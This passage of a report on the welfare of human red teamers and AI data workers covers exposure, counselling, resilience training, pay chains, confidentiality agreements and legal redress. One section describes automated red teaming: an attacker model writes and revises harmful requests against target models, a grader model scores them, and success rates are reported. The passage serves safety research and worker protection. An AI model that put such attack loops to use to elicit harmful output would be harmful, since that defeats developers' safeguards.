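Rotating testers between harm categories mostly spreads exposure across more people rather than reducing the total. Suppose that testing a chatbot's responses about child abuse takes 40 hours. One tester could do it in a week, or ten testers could do four hours each. If the harm comes mainly from long, concentrated exposure, using ten testers is better, but if a single vivid description can leave someone with lasting memories, rotation exposes ten people to that risk instead of one. Rotation can also make the tests worse, because newcomers miss coded language that a specialist would recognise.

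Pendse and colleagues recommend giving red teamers a variety of projects. They draw on advice that social workers should get varied cases from their managers, so that they can use all their skills and the work doesn't become routine. Variety might reduce burnout even if exposure to harmful material stays the same.

Moving someone to a milder category may not give them much of a rest. At the outsourcing company in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, teams with less severe material still occasionally saw plainly harmful items. Red teamers have more control over their topics, but a model can produce something worse than they asked for. A week of checking how an app performs on a weak network would be a more reliable break.

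Opting out protects the person who does it, but someone else may then have to do the work, as happened at one company in Ren and colleagues' study, where women took over pornography testing. An employer who lets people refuse a category has to do less of that testing, hire more people or automate part of it. Otherwise the colleagues who feel least able to refuse will do the most of it.

### Using models to test other models

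In automated red teaming, one AI model attacks another. A person gives the attacking model an instruction that names a type of harm. The attacker writes a request and sends it to the model under test, and a third model grades the reply. If the attack fails, the attacker revises its request and tries again. People therefore don't have to write every request or read every reply.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, used such a system to measure how much the human instruction affects the result. They started with five instructions that organisations including Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A model rewrote these into 45 versions that named different harms in varying detail. Each version led to 100 attacks on each of five models, or 22,500 in all. After technical failures, 20,812 replies remained.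 Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, graded each reply out of ten, and about 17% scored six or more, which counted as a successful attack. At a minute per reply, one person would have needed almost 350 hours to read them all.

Attacks succeeded more often when the instruction contained worked examples (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without them) and less often when it defined the harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7%). The original instructions also differed in other ways, so examples and definitions may not explain all of these gaps. But Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the harm, and that also changed the success rate. A low rate can therefore result from a poor instruction rather than a safe model. People still have to choose the harms, write the instructions and decide whether to trust the result. Writing an instruction about suicide requires thinking hard about suicide, but perhaps for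 an afternoon instead of through hundreds of conversations.

Automation also has gaps. Feffer and colleagues had to turn off the attacking model's reasoning mode because the model refused to write attacks with it on. If models refuse to play a child abuser, people may still have to, although it is one of the roles testers would most like to hand over.

### What people still have to read

Somebody also has to check the grading model's work. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment, checking only the replies that the model marked as harmful would have meant reading about 3,600 replies in 60 hours, and would have saved nearly 290 hours. But almost all the skipped replies would have been refusals or other harmless text, so the checker would have read about as many harmful replies as if she had read everything, without the harmless ones in between.

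Reading random samples would reduce her exposure much more. In less than seven hours, she could read 200 of the replies marked as harmful and 200 of the others, enough to estimate how often the grading model is wrong in each group to within about seven percentage points. She would see roughly 200 harmful replies instead of 3,600, but each hour would be more unpleasant because they would make up half of her reading instead of a sixth. Samples can miss rare but serious failures, so developers will still want people to look at some of the worst cases.

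Feffer and colleagues read some of the conversations and came across accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. They warn that people who review automated output face similar exposure to people who red-team by hand. They didn't measure anyone's distress, but the warning is plausible because reviewers, like content moderators, judge one item after another that they didn't ask for. Findings about moderators should therefore apply better to reviewers than to testers who write their own prompts. Reviewers may also avoid the guilt that some testers feel about what they have written.

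The cases that automation leaves to people may be unusually disturbing. Pendse and colleagues expect human testers to concentrate on material that automated methods cover poorly because it is rare in their training data, and they think this material could be more consistently disturbing. Mihalache and Szostak describe a different change in content moderation, where software handles the clear violations and people get the ambiguous cases. Deciding whether a joke is racist, for example, may be tiring rather than traumatic. Automation could therefore make testing more distressing for some people and only more tiring for others, depending on which cases the software can't handle.

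Most published research on red teaming now describes automated methods. Of the 228 works that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 describe automated methods and 38 describe testing by people. These counts don't measure how much human testing AI companies still do, because researchers publish new methods while companies often keep their testing confidential. The review also lists 13 ways in which instructions for red teaming differ, including their length, the expertise they require and the incentives they offer. None of the 13 concerns how much harmful material a tester may have to read, although some exercises had time limits, from 30 minutes to two weeks.

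A company would have to publish how many harmful replies its staff read in each category before and after introducing automation to show whether it protects them. Automated tests are cheap, so the company may run more of them. If it runs ten times as many and staff still check one reply in 50, they will read ten times as much. The company can avoid this by setting a fixed number of replies for each person to check instead of a percentage.

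## Counselling, training and recovery after testing

A tester who has spent the afternoon prompting an AI system to describe child abuse may need several kinds of help. Counsellors try to relieve symptoms she already has. Resilience trainers teach her ways to calm herself and cope, ideally before she needs a counsellor. Colleagues can make her feel less alone. In a debriefing, she talks through a session with other people. De-roling, a routine taken from acting, helps her step out of the part she has been playing. Most measurements of such help concern training and counselling for content moderators.

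### Resilience training at TaskUs

TaskUs, an outsourcing company, runs a resilience programme for its moderators. Coaches and licensed mental health professionals lead the sessions during paid working hours, and 80% to 90% of staff attend. Themes include music, movement, computer games, calming the nervous system and "nurturing inner speech". Moderators spend most of the time on exercises, role play and discussion, because the designers wanted them to practise skills rather than hear about them.

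*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* covers 311 TaskUs moderators whose main job was to review highly graphic material. The researchers, who also all worked for TaskUs, surveyed staff every six months from May 2022 to November 2023 and grouped the answers into stages by length of service. Only 131 people had a survey from the last stage.

| Measure and range | All 311, 0–3 months in the job | All 311, 5–10 months | Remaining 131, 11–16 months | Same 131 at 0–3 months |
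|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 21.10 | 21.50 | 21.16 | 20.19 |
| Burnout (10–50) | 17.50 | 18.65 | 18.02 | 16.85 |
| Compassion satisfaction, or pleasure in helping others (10–50) | 44.90 | 43.67 | 43.63 | 45.18 |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.49 | 34.83 | 34.87 | 35.74 |

Secondary traumatic stress stayed at about 21, which is low on the questionnaire's scale. Resilience and compassion satisfaction fell slightly. Burnout rose by 1.16 points among the 131 people who completed all three surveys, although the abstract reports a small "decline" in burnout as well. The researchers probably meant a decline in wellbeing, but anyone who reads only the abstract will think that burnout improved. Over the first six months, burnout rose by 1.15 points among all 311 people, which was highly significant. The researchers write that it didn't change significantly in that period,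 but this is true only of the 131.

These changes are small, and few people would notice a one-point difference in themselves. General stress may have changed more, but the researchers added the stress questionnaire late, so nobody answered it at both the first and last stages. The 110 newcomers who answered it averaged 11.95 out of 40, in the low range, and the 131 longest-serving moderators averaged 15.07, in the moderate range. This gap would be statistically significant on a standard test for two separate groups, but the groups joined the company at different times, which could also explain it.

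### Why stable scores don't show that the training worked

TaskUs had no comparison group, so its scores can't show whether the programme helped. If secondary traumatic stress would have risen from 21 to 26 without the programme, then the programme prevented a good deal of harm. If it would have stayed at 21 anyway, the programme made no difference. If it would have fallen to 18 as people got used to the job, the programme made things worse.

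The researchers use earlier studies of distressed moderators in place of a control group. But those moderators worked for other companies, and TaskUs selects its staff with a psychological test meant to predict who will cope. The researchers also note that the TaskUs moderators scored higher on resilience than ambulance staff (28.9) or American combat troops (28.1). The TaskUs moderators' resilience was highest at the first survey, so selection probably explains their high scores better than training does.

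The first survey came too late to serve as a true baseline. People had been in the job for just over two months on average, so their starting scores already included any harm from the first weeks. The study also included only people who had stayed for at least five months, which left out anyone who quit earlier.

The group's average score for secondary traumatic stress stayed level partly because people with higher scores were missing from the last survey. The published averages imply that the 180 people who were missing had earlier scored 21.8 and then 22.3, compared with 20.2 and 20.4 for the 131 who remained. The researchers don't know how many of the 180 had left, had joined too recently or had chosen not to answer. Among the 131, the score rose by about one point, which could easily be chance.

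TaskUs has a commercial interest in showing that its moderators are safe. The research team was separate from the people who ran the programme, and it promised staff that their answers wouldn't affect their jobs, but some may still have hesitated to tell their employer how bad they felt. The researchers acknowledge most of these weaknesses but still describe the stable trauma scores as "underlining the protective effect of the intervention program", a claim the data don't support.

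### Counselling and the people who use it

Spence and DeMarco asked moderators at another company about its wellbeing service. Of the 159 who answered, 27 used it often, 82 occasionally and 50 never. Users had less secondary trauma than non-users (p = .036), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in general distress (p of about .07) or wellbeing. The p-values for trauma and distress are too close to show that the service helps with one but not the other.

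A survey that compares people who had counselling with people who didn't can miss a real benefit, because people who feel worse are more likely to seek help. Suppose counselling lowers distress scores by five points, and the people who go start at 18 while those who don't go are at 13. Afterwards both groups score 13, so the survey shows no difference. A survey could also overstate the benefit if people with considerate managers, who may be less distressed anyway, find it easier to take time off for an appointment.

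The moderators themselves saw benefits. Some 61% said the service made them feel heard or valued, which is worth something even if symptoms don't change. Forty percent thought it had improved their mental health, although only 9% reported taking fewer sick days.

Red teamers may use counselling less than other content workers. All 67 people in the AURA survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support. Five of the nine red teamers had used it, compared with 43 of the other 58. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the red teaming role was still too new for people to seek help, and the nine also had shorter exposure. In the interviews, one content worker said that wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors", meaning staff of outside suppliers. Another found therapy at work a waste of time because it excluded problems from outside work, while a third benefited from workplace coaching.

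Some people avoid counselling because they don't want to describe what they have seen. Pendse and colleagues cite studies in which moderators feared traumatising the counsellor or preferred to leave work at work. Pendse and colleagues therefore suggest offering red teamers alternatives such as journaling, which don't require them to describe the material to anyone.

### Fear that the employer will find out

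In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 49 of the 159 moderators worried at least somewhat about the confidentiality of the service. They had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower wellbeing than their colleagues. Worry about confidentiality was much more strongly related to these outcomes than use of the service was.

Worry about confidentiality could make counselling less effective, because people who expect their manager to hear about a session will probably leave out the worst parts. But distress could also cause the worry, since people who are already unwell have more to hide. Spence and DeMarco tested whether using the service was associated with better scores only among people who trusted it, and found no sign of this. They suspect that worried moderators still attend but engage less.

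Employers should address the worry whichever explanation is right. Pendse and colleagues recommend a clear separation between the company and whoever provides the support. For example, an outside counsellor could tell the employer only the total number of sessions, and use the first appointment to explain to the red teamer any exceptions, such as an immediate danger to someone's life. Red teamers also need written permission to discuss their work with the counsellor. Without it, a tester who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may feel unable to explain what her nightmares are about.

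### Support from colleagues

Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study of red teaming in China offered no formal psychological support, so team members looked after one another or put up with the distress. One tester said, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Another company, which was testing a therapy chatbot, arranged for distressed users who were helping with the test to have face-to-face conversations and, in serious cases, see a counsellor. Paid testers could benefit from the same support.

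Colleagues understand the work without a long explanation. One red teamer in AURA liked group therapy because it showed how many others were going through the same thing, and another content worker valued regular walks with colleagues. These accounts fit the earlier finding that moderators who talked to colleagues about upsetting material tended to be less distressed.

Informal support can also spread the harm. A tester in Ren and colleagues' study felt they were contributing to their colleagues' mental suffering. A content worker in AURA compared seeking comfort from loved ones at home to "second-hand smoke". Teams can reduce this risk by agreeing to talk about how the work made them feel without describing the output, and by first asking whether a colleague has the energy to listen.

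Pendse and colleagues propose that companies pay current and former testers to act as peer advocates, much as some newsrooms have a staff member who looks out for distressed journalists and points them to support. They also suggest groups that bring together testers from several companies, which would suit contractors who work alone. Testers may be able to discuss how they feel in these groups without breaching their non-disclosure agreements, which generally cover the faults they find.

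### Clinical debriefing has a poor record

*Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* recounts that one form of debriefing was common in the 1980s and 1990s. Anyone exposed to a frightening event could get a single session within hours or days, whether or not they had symptoms. In the session, survivors shared their experiences, learned about typical reactions and prepared for future encounters. After a negative review in 1997, most treatment guidelines came to advise against offering these sessions routinely.

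*Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* summarises two later reviews, which covered 13 trials and found no evidence that a single session prevents PTSD. In one review, six of 11 trials showed no effect and two showed harm, which was more likely in the studies with the longest follow-up. The patients included survivors of car accidents and violence, and women who had miscarried.

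*Revisiting the debriefing debate* looked at debriefing after trauma at work. Four controlled studies found a significant benefit and one found significant harm, but the combined results gave no consistent evidence that debriefing reduces symptoms. The researchers originally included studies that only compared people before and after a session, but removed them because the improvements were suspiciously large and people might have recovered just as well without help. The TaskUs study has the same weakness, although its scores stayed level instead of improving.

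*Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* suggests that debriefing might do harm because going over the event again can interfere with natural recovery. A company should therefore not require every tester to recount the worst thing she read that day.

Pendse and colleagues recommend a form of debriefing taken from the theatre, where performers meet regularly to discuss how it felt to play their characters. Red teamers would discuss which strategies worked and how they felt when an attack succeeded, to show them that other people react the same way and that their reactions don't reveal something bad about them. The trials of clinical debriefing don't count directly against this approach because it is different enough. But a meeting about successful attacks could easily turn into gruesome descriptions, so whoever leads it should keep the discussion to the role and the feelings, and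 make attendance optional.

### Stepping out of the role

Actors de-role to remind themselves who they are apart from the character. Pendse and colleagues adapt this for red teamers and add preparations that journalists and photographers use before they look at violent images. Combined, their suggestions for one session would go roughly like this:

1. Before she starts, the tester asks someone who has handled similar material what it is like, and imagines herself coping well. She may also use a small ritual, such as putting on an imaginary raincoat.
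2. She logs in with a username or computer profile that she uses only for red teaming. Actors ideally de-role in a separate room, and this is a substitute for people who work from home.
3. While she writes as a harasser, she thinks of him as another person working beside her. Some actors imagine their character as a friend, but few testers would want to befriend a harasser.
4. When she has finished, she logs out of the profile and does something that belongs to her own life.
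5. Later she discusses the experience with other testers, preferably somewhere the company doesn't run.

Pendse and colleagues propose these routines by analogy and haven't tested them on red teamers. Even the evidence from acting is mostly personal accounts. In *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience*, people who play patients for medical students compared de-roling to hanging up a coat that holds all the character's problems. One had played a scene about bad news about 28 times and didn't find it taxing, because it drew on nothing personal.

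Red teamers may well draw on personal experience, as many participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* did. A tester who does this can step out of the harasser's role afterwards, but the memories she used are her own. De-roling is more likely to help someone who worries about being good at imitating racists, and it can't remove images that are already in a tester's head.

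Pendse and colleagues also want managers to present red teaming as a creative skill, or as bearing witness to harm on behalf of the people a model might hurt. This could ease unwarranted guilt, but managers shouldn't use it to talk testers out of reasonable objections, such as when a client won't reveal what the work is for. Telling testers which safety features resulted from their findings seems a better way to give the work meaning, because they can see whether it did any good.

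### What AI companies say they offer

OpenAI and Microsoft both acknowledge that red teamers need support. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in 2024, call mental health resources, fair compensation and informed consent "crucial". They don't specify what the resources are, how long outside testers can use them or how many have done so. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, recommends mental health resources and procedures that let testers disengage when they need to. The team says it draws on and contributes to wellbeing research, but it also gives no figures on how much the resources are used.

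Anthropic's 2022 survey of its crowdworkers is more informative than a statement of principle, but a survey does not itself provide support. At DEF CON in 2024, four of Meta's red teamers asked the audience to "be kind to your red teams", but their appeal is little evidence of what Meta provides.

The available evidence on the use of counselling can't show whether these companies do what they say. Zhang and colleagues deliberately didn't ask people where they worked, and Ren and colleagues' interviewees were in China. Company practice may also have changed since these documents appeared. A company could show whether it keeps to its statements by publishing how many testers it had in a year, including contractors, how many were entitled to counselling, how many used it and how long they waited. Small teams would need to combine several years' figures so that nobody could identify who had used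 it.

### A trial that could settle the question

The TaskUs researchers argue that a control group would be unethical because it would deny moderators a necessary safety measure. Their argument assumes that the programme works. Clinical debriefing also seemed plainly beneficial, but later tests cast doubt on its benefits.

A fair trial could give everyone access to counselling and test what resilience training adds to it. Half the red teams would get the training. The other half would get general information about stress and the same amount of paid time away from testing, because an hour off each week might help whatever people do with it. *Evaluating the effectiveness of a group-based resilience intervention versus psychoeducation* (Wild, El-Salahi and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison for emergency workers in England. Another option is a waiting list, which *A Group Intervention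 to Promote Resilience in Nursing Professionals* used with nurses. Everyone eventually gets the training, so the comparison lasts only until the second group starts.

A trial should randomly assign whole teams, since colleagues would otherwise pass on what they had learned. Joyce, Shand and colleagues (2019), in *Resilience@Work Mindfulness Program*, randomised first responders in groups. Assigning teams requires more people than assigning individuals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, or about 2.5 points on the trauma scale that TaskUs used, a trial would need roughly 350 testers assigned individually. With teams of ten whose members' scores are slightly correlated, it would need about 500, plus extra for dropouts, so several companies would probably have to take part.

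University researchers should run the trial and show employers only the overall results. Testers would answer questions about trauma symptoms, burnout, sleep and guilt before their first session and again after three, six and nine months, even if they had left the job. Interviewers could assess some testers for PTSD and depression without knowing each tester's group. The training would have worked if scores stayed level in the training group and worsened in the other. If both groups stayed level, the training would have made no measurable difference over those nine months, even if testers enjoyed it.

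Companies that refuse to randomise could introduce the training at different offices at different times and compare the offices. Gauthier and colleagues recommend this kind of quasi-experiment for measuring the effect of policy changes. However, the offices may differ in other ways.

De-roling would be much easier to test. Volunteers could write as a hostile persona for 45 minutes, then be randomly assigned to spend ten minutes either de-roling or resting. They would report any guilt or intrusive thoughts that evening and a week later. About 130 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect of half a standard deviation.

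## Pay, employment status and redress for injury

A red teamer who needs sick pay, counselling or compensation first has to work out which company owes it to her. The developer whose model she attacks often doesn't employ her, and the firm that sends her the tasks may not employ her either.

### From developer to tester

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new chatbot will encourage self-harm. It orders several thousand attempts to make the chatbot do so from a vendor, a company that sells human data work, and they agree on a price and a deadline. The vendor can use its own employees, hire people through a staffing firm or offer the tasks to self-employed workers on an online platform. It then checks the testers' prompts and ratings and sends them to the developer.

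Such chains are common across data work. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of these intermediaries, of which Amazon appears to use 18. Silva relied on public sources, so the real numbers are probably higher.

Some vendors also use subcontractors. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union for Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes people who work on Google's AI through the vendor GlobalLogic. GlobalLogic employs some of them directly, and at least seven subcontractors employ the others. One worker at the subcontractor Digitive had no holiday pay, sick pay or paid leave, which GlobalLogic's own employees did get, and had to find health insurance elsewhere.

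Pay shrinks along the chain because each company keeps part of the price. Workers at the last step are often temps or self-employed and tend to have no health cover. It is harder to establish who is responsible for them. According to Silva, when data workers took Google and Meta to court, both companies denied being the employer and pointed to their vendors. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, argues that companies designed these structures to shift risk away from themselves, and that many workers fall outside national labour law as a result. Developers also have ordinary reasons to outsource, such as needing 500 testers in March and none in April, but the tester still goes without sick pay.

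A vendor that wants to treat testers better may not be able to afford it. Silva found that a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. The vendor Appen got about 30% of its income from Google until Google ended the contract in 2024. Appen then cut its costs by $13.5 million and dismissed at least 100 employees. A vendor that depends this heavily on one client will hesitate to raise its prices to pay for counselling.

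The developer has much more power to fix this. It could write a minimum wage, paid breaks and health cover into the contract and pay enough to fund them. Buyers already impose other conditions. Amazon screens the data-work vendors in its online marketplace for cybersecurity and checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no sign that it screens the vendors for working conditions.

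### What the work pays

The best-known pay figure is several years old. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in *TIME*, reported that the outsourcing firm Sama paid workers between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, depending on seniority and performance, to help make ChatGPT less toxic. Business Today repeated this range in its account of a later CBS investigation. OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of pieces of text in November 2021, according to an extract in *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2023). OpenAI's contracts gave Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers received, though Sama also had to cover its premises and supervisors from that. The workers labelled descriptions of violence and abuse, so they were data workers rather than red teamers.

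More recent figures come from the survey behind *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released on 30 September. Between April and July, 160 US data workers completed a questionnaire, and 15 of them also gave interviews. The organisers tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks. People with grievances had more reason to answer, and the organisations behind the survey campaign for better conditions, so the percentages may not hold for US data workers as a whole. The survey also doesn't report red teamers' pay separately.

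The respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and 62% said their employer offered no mental health support. One per cent had a time limit on work with sensitive content.

Self-employed respondents had a higher median rate than part-time employees. But in the United States, self-employed workers have no right to a minimum wage, to overtime or to workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees who are injured at work. (The report puts the self-employed at 23% of respondents in one place and 19% in another.)

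Specialists can earn far more. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more for lawyers, programmers, bankers and others who train and evaluate models, although the work is precarious. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks the platforms' public job advertisements, shows that rates differ widely even within one kind of work.

| Work | Hourly rate | What the figure measures |
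|---|---|---|
| Labelling toxic text for OpenAI in Kenya, from 2021 | $1.32–$2 | Take-home pay |
| US data work, 2025: part-time employees | $14.60 | Median reported by workers |
| US data work, 2025: full-time employees | $21.00 | Median reported by workers |
| US data work, 2025: self-employed | $20.50 | Median reported by workers |
| AI training in law, medicine and finance, December 2026 | $24–$300 | Advertised rates at the lowest- and highest-paying platforms |

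Advertised rates can be well above what people earn. Steve McKinney, who worked for Scale AI's Outlier platform, alleges that it promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce or deny payments, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). Work can also stop without notice. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site ifeng, follows a writer who took a job with the vendor Mercor and was counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Nobody told her who the client was or what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it was over.

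### Hours that nobody pays for

Waiting for tasks also lowers people's effective hourly pay. In the American survey, 26% of respondents spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for work, and only 30% received any pay for such time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours makes $435 a week. If she also spends eight unpaid hours waiting, she makes that $435 over 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

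Red teamers can face an even harsher rule. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers on "adversarial probing" tasks had to keep going until they got the model to break, and earned nothing if they hadn't done so within two hours.

Suppose such a task pays $40 and a tester succeeds with one task in four. She earns $40 for up to eight hours' work, or as little as $5 an hour. Her earnings fall as the developer makes the model safer, and she has a reason to try more extreme requests as the deadline approaches. Yet the developer learns from her failed attempts which safeguards work. We can't tell from one worker's account how common this rule is, but no developer should accept it from a vendor. Paying testers for their time would remove the problem.

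### People who read ChatGPT and Copilot conversations

Data workers can come across disturbing material even when their job has nothing to do with safety. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to improve ChatGPT's replies. They read real users' conversations, summarise what each user wants, and rate and criticise several possible replies. The dashboard leaves out usernames, and OpenAI tries to filter out personal details, but some get through. The instructions tell contractors to pass on any task that raises a safety concern, so they have to read enough of it to notice the concern.

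Two weeks later, Cox's *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (2026) described similar work on Microsoft's chatbot. Contractors are hired to compare edited pictures and pick the one that better matches the user's request, not to flag offensive material. Many of the requests are sexual, such as shortening a real woman's skirt, and one seemed designed to produce a suggestive picture of young girls. Others promote anorexia. "I recoiled," one contractor wrote on an internal message board.

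Neither report gives pay rates or measures anyone's health, and leaked messages can't show how often such requests appear. But there is probably a gap in protection, because an employer that reserves counselling and exposure limits for people with "moderator" or "red teamer" in their job title would miss these workers. In one respect their work may be harder than red teaming, because the people in the photographs are real and may not have consented.

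The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that searches millions of messages for dangerous conversations and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. The workload is itself a risk, as it is for overbooked red teams.

### What confidentiality agreements prevent

A developer has good reasons to keep some things secret. If a tester finds a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, nobody should publish the method before the developer has fixed the fault. But non-disclosure agreements often cover much more than such findings, or workers believe they do.

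Workers who have signed one may not feel able to warn others. The person who told Cox about the Copilot prompts insisted on anonymity because they weren't allowed to speak to the press. Applicants for the same job therefore have to rely on what the vendor tells them.

The agreements can also cut people off from help. FES, a German political foundation, describes a data worker whose agreement stopped her from explaining her job even to her psychotherapist. She reviewed graphic material every day but had to say she worked for a call centre, and the counselling didn't help. If she later claimed compensation, her medical records would describe a call-centre worker with unexplained symptoms.

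Workers also need to share information about their jobs before they can organise. Two people who test the same model for different vendors may not know that they have a client in common, or that one of them earns half as much as the other. US labour law protects most private-sector employees, but not independent contractors, when they discuss pay and conditions with one another, whatever they have signed. Even a worker with a legal right to speak may keep quiet if she thinks she could lose her job by making a mistake.

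A narrower confidentiality agreement would protect the developer just as well. It could cover the unreleased model, the client's data and the wording of successful attacks, and explicitly allow workers to discuss their pay, their hours, the general type of material and their own symptoms.

### Organising and its risks

Data workers have won some improvements by organising. With help from the Alphabet Workers Union, people who rate Google's search results got their first pay rise in 2023, from as little as $10 an hour to $14, with a promise of $15 by the end of the year. In 2024, a group at Accenture who worked on Google's help pages negotiated six weeks' severance pay, 30 days' notice of redundancies and a ban on software that records keystrokes and mouse movements. Testers whose projects may end at any time would benefit from similar terms.

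Workers can lose these gains. Silva points out that Google ended its contract with Appen a year after Appen's workers won a pay rise. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would give the work to new suppliers. The case shows that a client can move work elsewhere after a vendor's costs go up, though the timing doesn't prove retaliation. Workers at GlobalLogic allege retaliation for speaking out, and media reports from September 2025 describe dismissals after complaints about pay and conditions. In January 2026, staff at Covalen in Dublin, whose work includes training AI for Meta, went on strike for union recognition and better pay.

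Data workers in Kenya founded the Data Labelers Association. One of them recalls in WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* that she had expected pay and rights to improve, but five years later they were only getting worse. Moderators have their own organisation, the African Content Moderators Union, and five of its members helped write Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues' *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025). Such research is useful because workers can't negotiate with the developer at the top of the chain if they don't know which company it is.

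Red teamers are harder to organise than moderators who share an office. Many work alone and for short periods, and outside experts may see testing as a favour or something to put on a CV. But a union could negotiate with the main vendors over payment for failed attacks, since the same rule would affect everyone on the platform.

### Extra pay for harmful work

Hazard pay is a higher rate for dangerous or unpleasant work. Under hazard pay, testers earn more for a day of checking a chatbot for child abuse content than for a day of checking its arithmetic, because the first is harder on them. The higher rate also makes harmful testing more expensive, which gives the employer a reason to cut any that isn't needed.

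Many data workers would struggle to refuse even an ordinary rate of pay, although a common objection to high pay, which some task designers raised, is that it could be an undue inducement. In the American survey, 25% of respondents relied on public assistance, and 22% had at some time been homeless because they couldn't afford housing. Also, 11% expected to be fired if they refused to sign a consent form for sensitive content.

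The Korean study of prejudice against regional universities paid each participant $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or $15.20 to $19 an hour. This is close to what American data workers earn and about twice South Korea's minimum wage, which was roughly $7 an hour in 2025. Participants spent only 45 minutes of the session red teaming, and the rate for that part alone would be about $51 an hour. The payment seems too small to tempt many people into something they dreaded, especially as they kept all of it if they stopped early. It might still have tempted an unemployed graduate more than a student with rich parents.

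A stronger objection is that the employer may pay the premium instead of preventing harm. If a tester earns $15 an hour and works eight hours a day, a premium of $1.50 an hour costs her employer $12 a day, while replacing one hour of testing with paid rest costs $15 in lost work. An employer that wants to look considerate at the lowest cost will pay the premium, and the tester will read harmful replies for as long as before.

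Hazard pay also gives a little money to everyone when the harm may be concentrated in a few people. Suppose a company gives each of its 20 testers $1,000 a year in hazard pay, and one of them becomes ill and loses $20,000 in wages and medical bills. Her hazard pay covers only $1,000 of that loss. If the company had spent the same $20,000 on insurance priced at no more than the expected loss, the policy could have covered her in full. Real insurance costs more than that, but would still help the injured tester far more than hazard pay does.

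Employers can therefore justify hazard pay in addition to rest, counselling and health cover, but not in place of them. They should also let a tester keep her rate when she moves to milder work. Otherwise, someone with nightmares will lose money by reporting them. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, proposed something similar to AWU-CWA and TechEquity: workers should spend no more than six months to a year on sensitive content, then move to another role with equivalent pay. The time limit is a guess, but equal pay makes sense whatever the limit is.

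### What an injured tester has to prove

In common-law countries such as the United States and Kenya, a person who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury.

The employment chain makes it difficult to establish who owed a tester a duty of care. Employers owe their employees a duty to provide reasonably safe work, but a platform can argue that a self-employed tester chose her own tasks and was responsible for her own safety. Silva quotes Scale AI describing the people on one of its platforms as independent contractors who decide when and how much they work. The developer can argue that the vendor was in charge. A tester would want evidence of who really controlled her work, such as developer instructions that set the topics, the deadline and the number of successful attacks required.

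To prove a breach, an injured red teamer has to show that a reasonable company would have done more. Nobody has established a safe limit for red teaming, so she can't show that her employer exceeded one. But OpenAI and Microsoft have both said publicly that testers need mental health support, which makes it difficult for a company in this industry to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the danger. A risk-acknowledgement form can also help her, because it shows that the company knew about the danger.

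Causation may be the hardest part of a claim to prove. The defendant can point to an earlier trauma, a divorce or another job. More than half of the respondents to the American survey had at least one other job, and a crowdworker may have seen upsetting material on three platforms in the same month. Few employers measure testers' health before the work starts. The records of what a tester read usually belong to the vendor or the client, and she may lose access to them as soon as the project ends. Doctors may also disagree about whether exposure to invented violence meets Criterion A4 for PTSD, though she could still claim for depression or another illness.

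Symptoms that appear late also make redress harder to get, because the law limits how long people have to sue. In California the limit for personal injury is usually two years, although it may run from when the person discovered the injury or should have discovered it. A tester who begins to avoid her own children 18 months after a project might not connect the two until a therapist suggests it, and the vendor may have closed by then.

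Injured employees in the United States can usually claim workers' compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. In exchange, they generally can't sue their employer for negligence. For a psychiatric injury, California requires that work be the predominant cause, and usually that the person has worked for the employer for at least six months. A tester on a three-month contract could therefore be refused compensation however ill she was, unless a sudden and extraordinary event caused her illness. Self-employed testers normally aren't covered.

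### The cases so far

Most of the people who have gone to court are content moderators. The open cases may have moved on since the dates given here.

| Case | What the claimants alleged | Outcome or latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| *Scola v. Facebook*, California, 2018 | Facebook failed to protect moderators from psychological injury | $52 million settlement announced in May 2020; final court approval in 2021 |
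| A moderator at a Meta subcontractor, Barcelona | His mental illness came from his work | Judgment in his favour, January 2024 |
| Daniel Motaung against Meta and Sama, Kenya, 2022 | Psychological injury, exploitation and dismissal for organising | Appeal court let the case go ahead, September 2024 |
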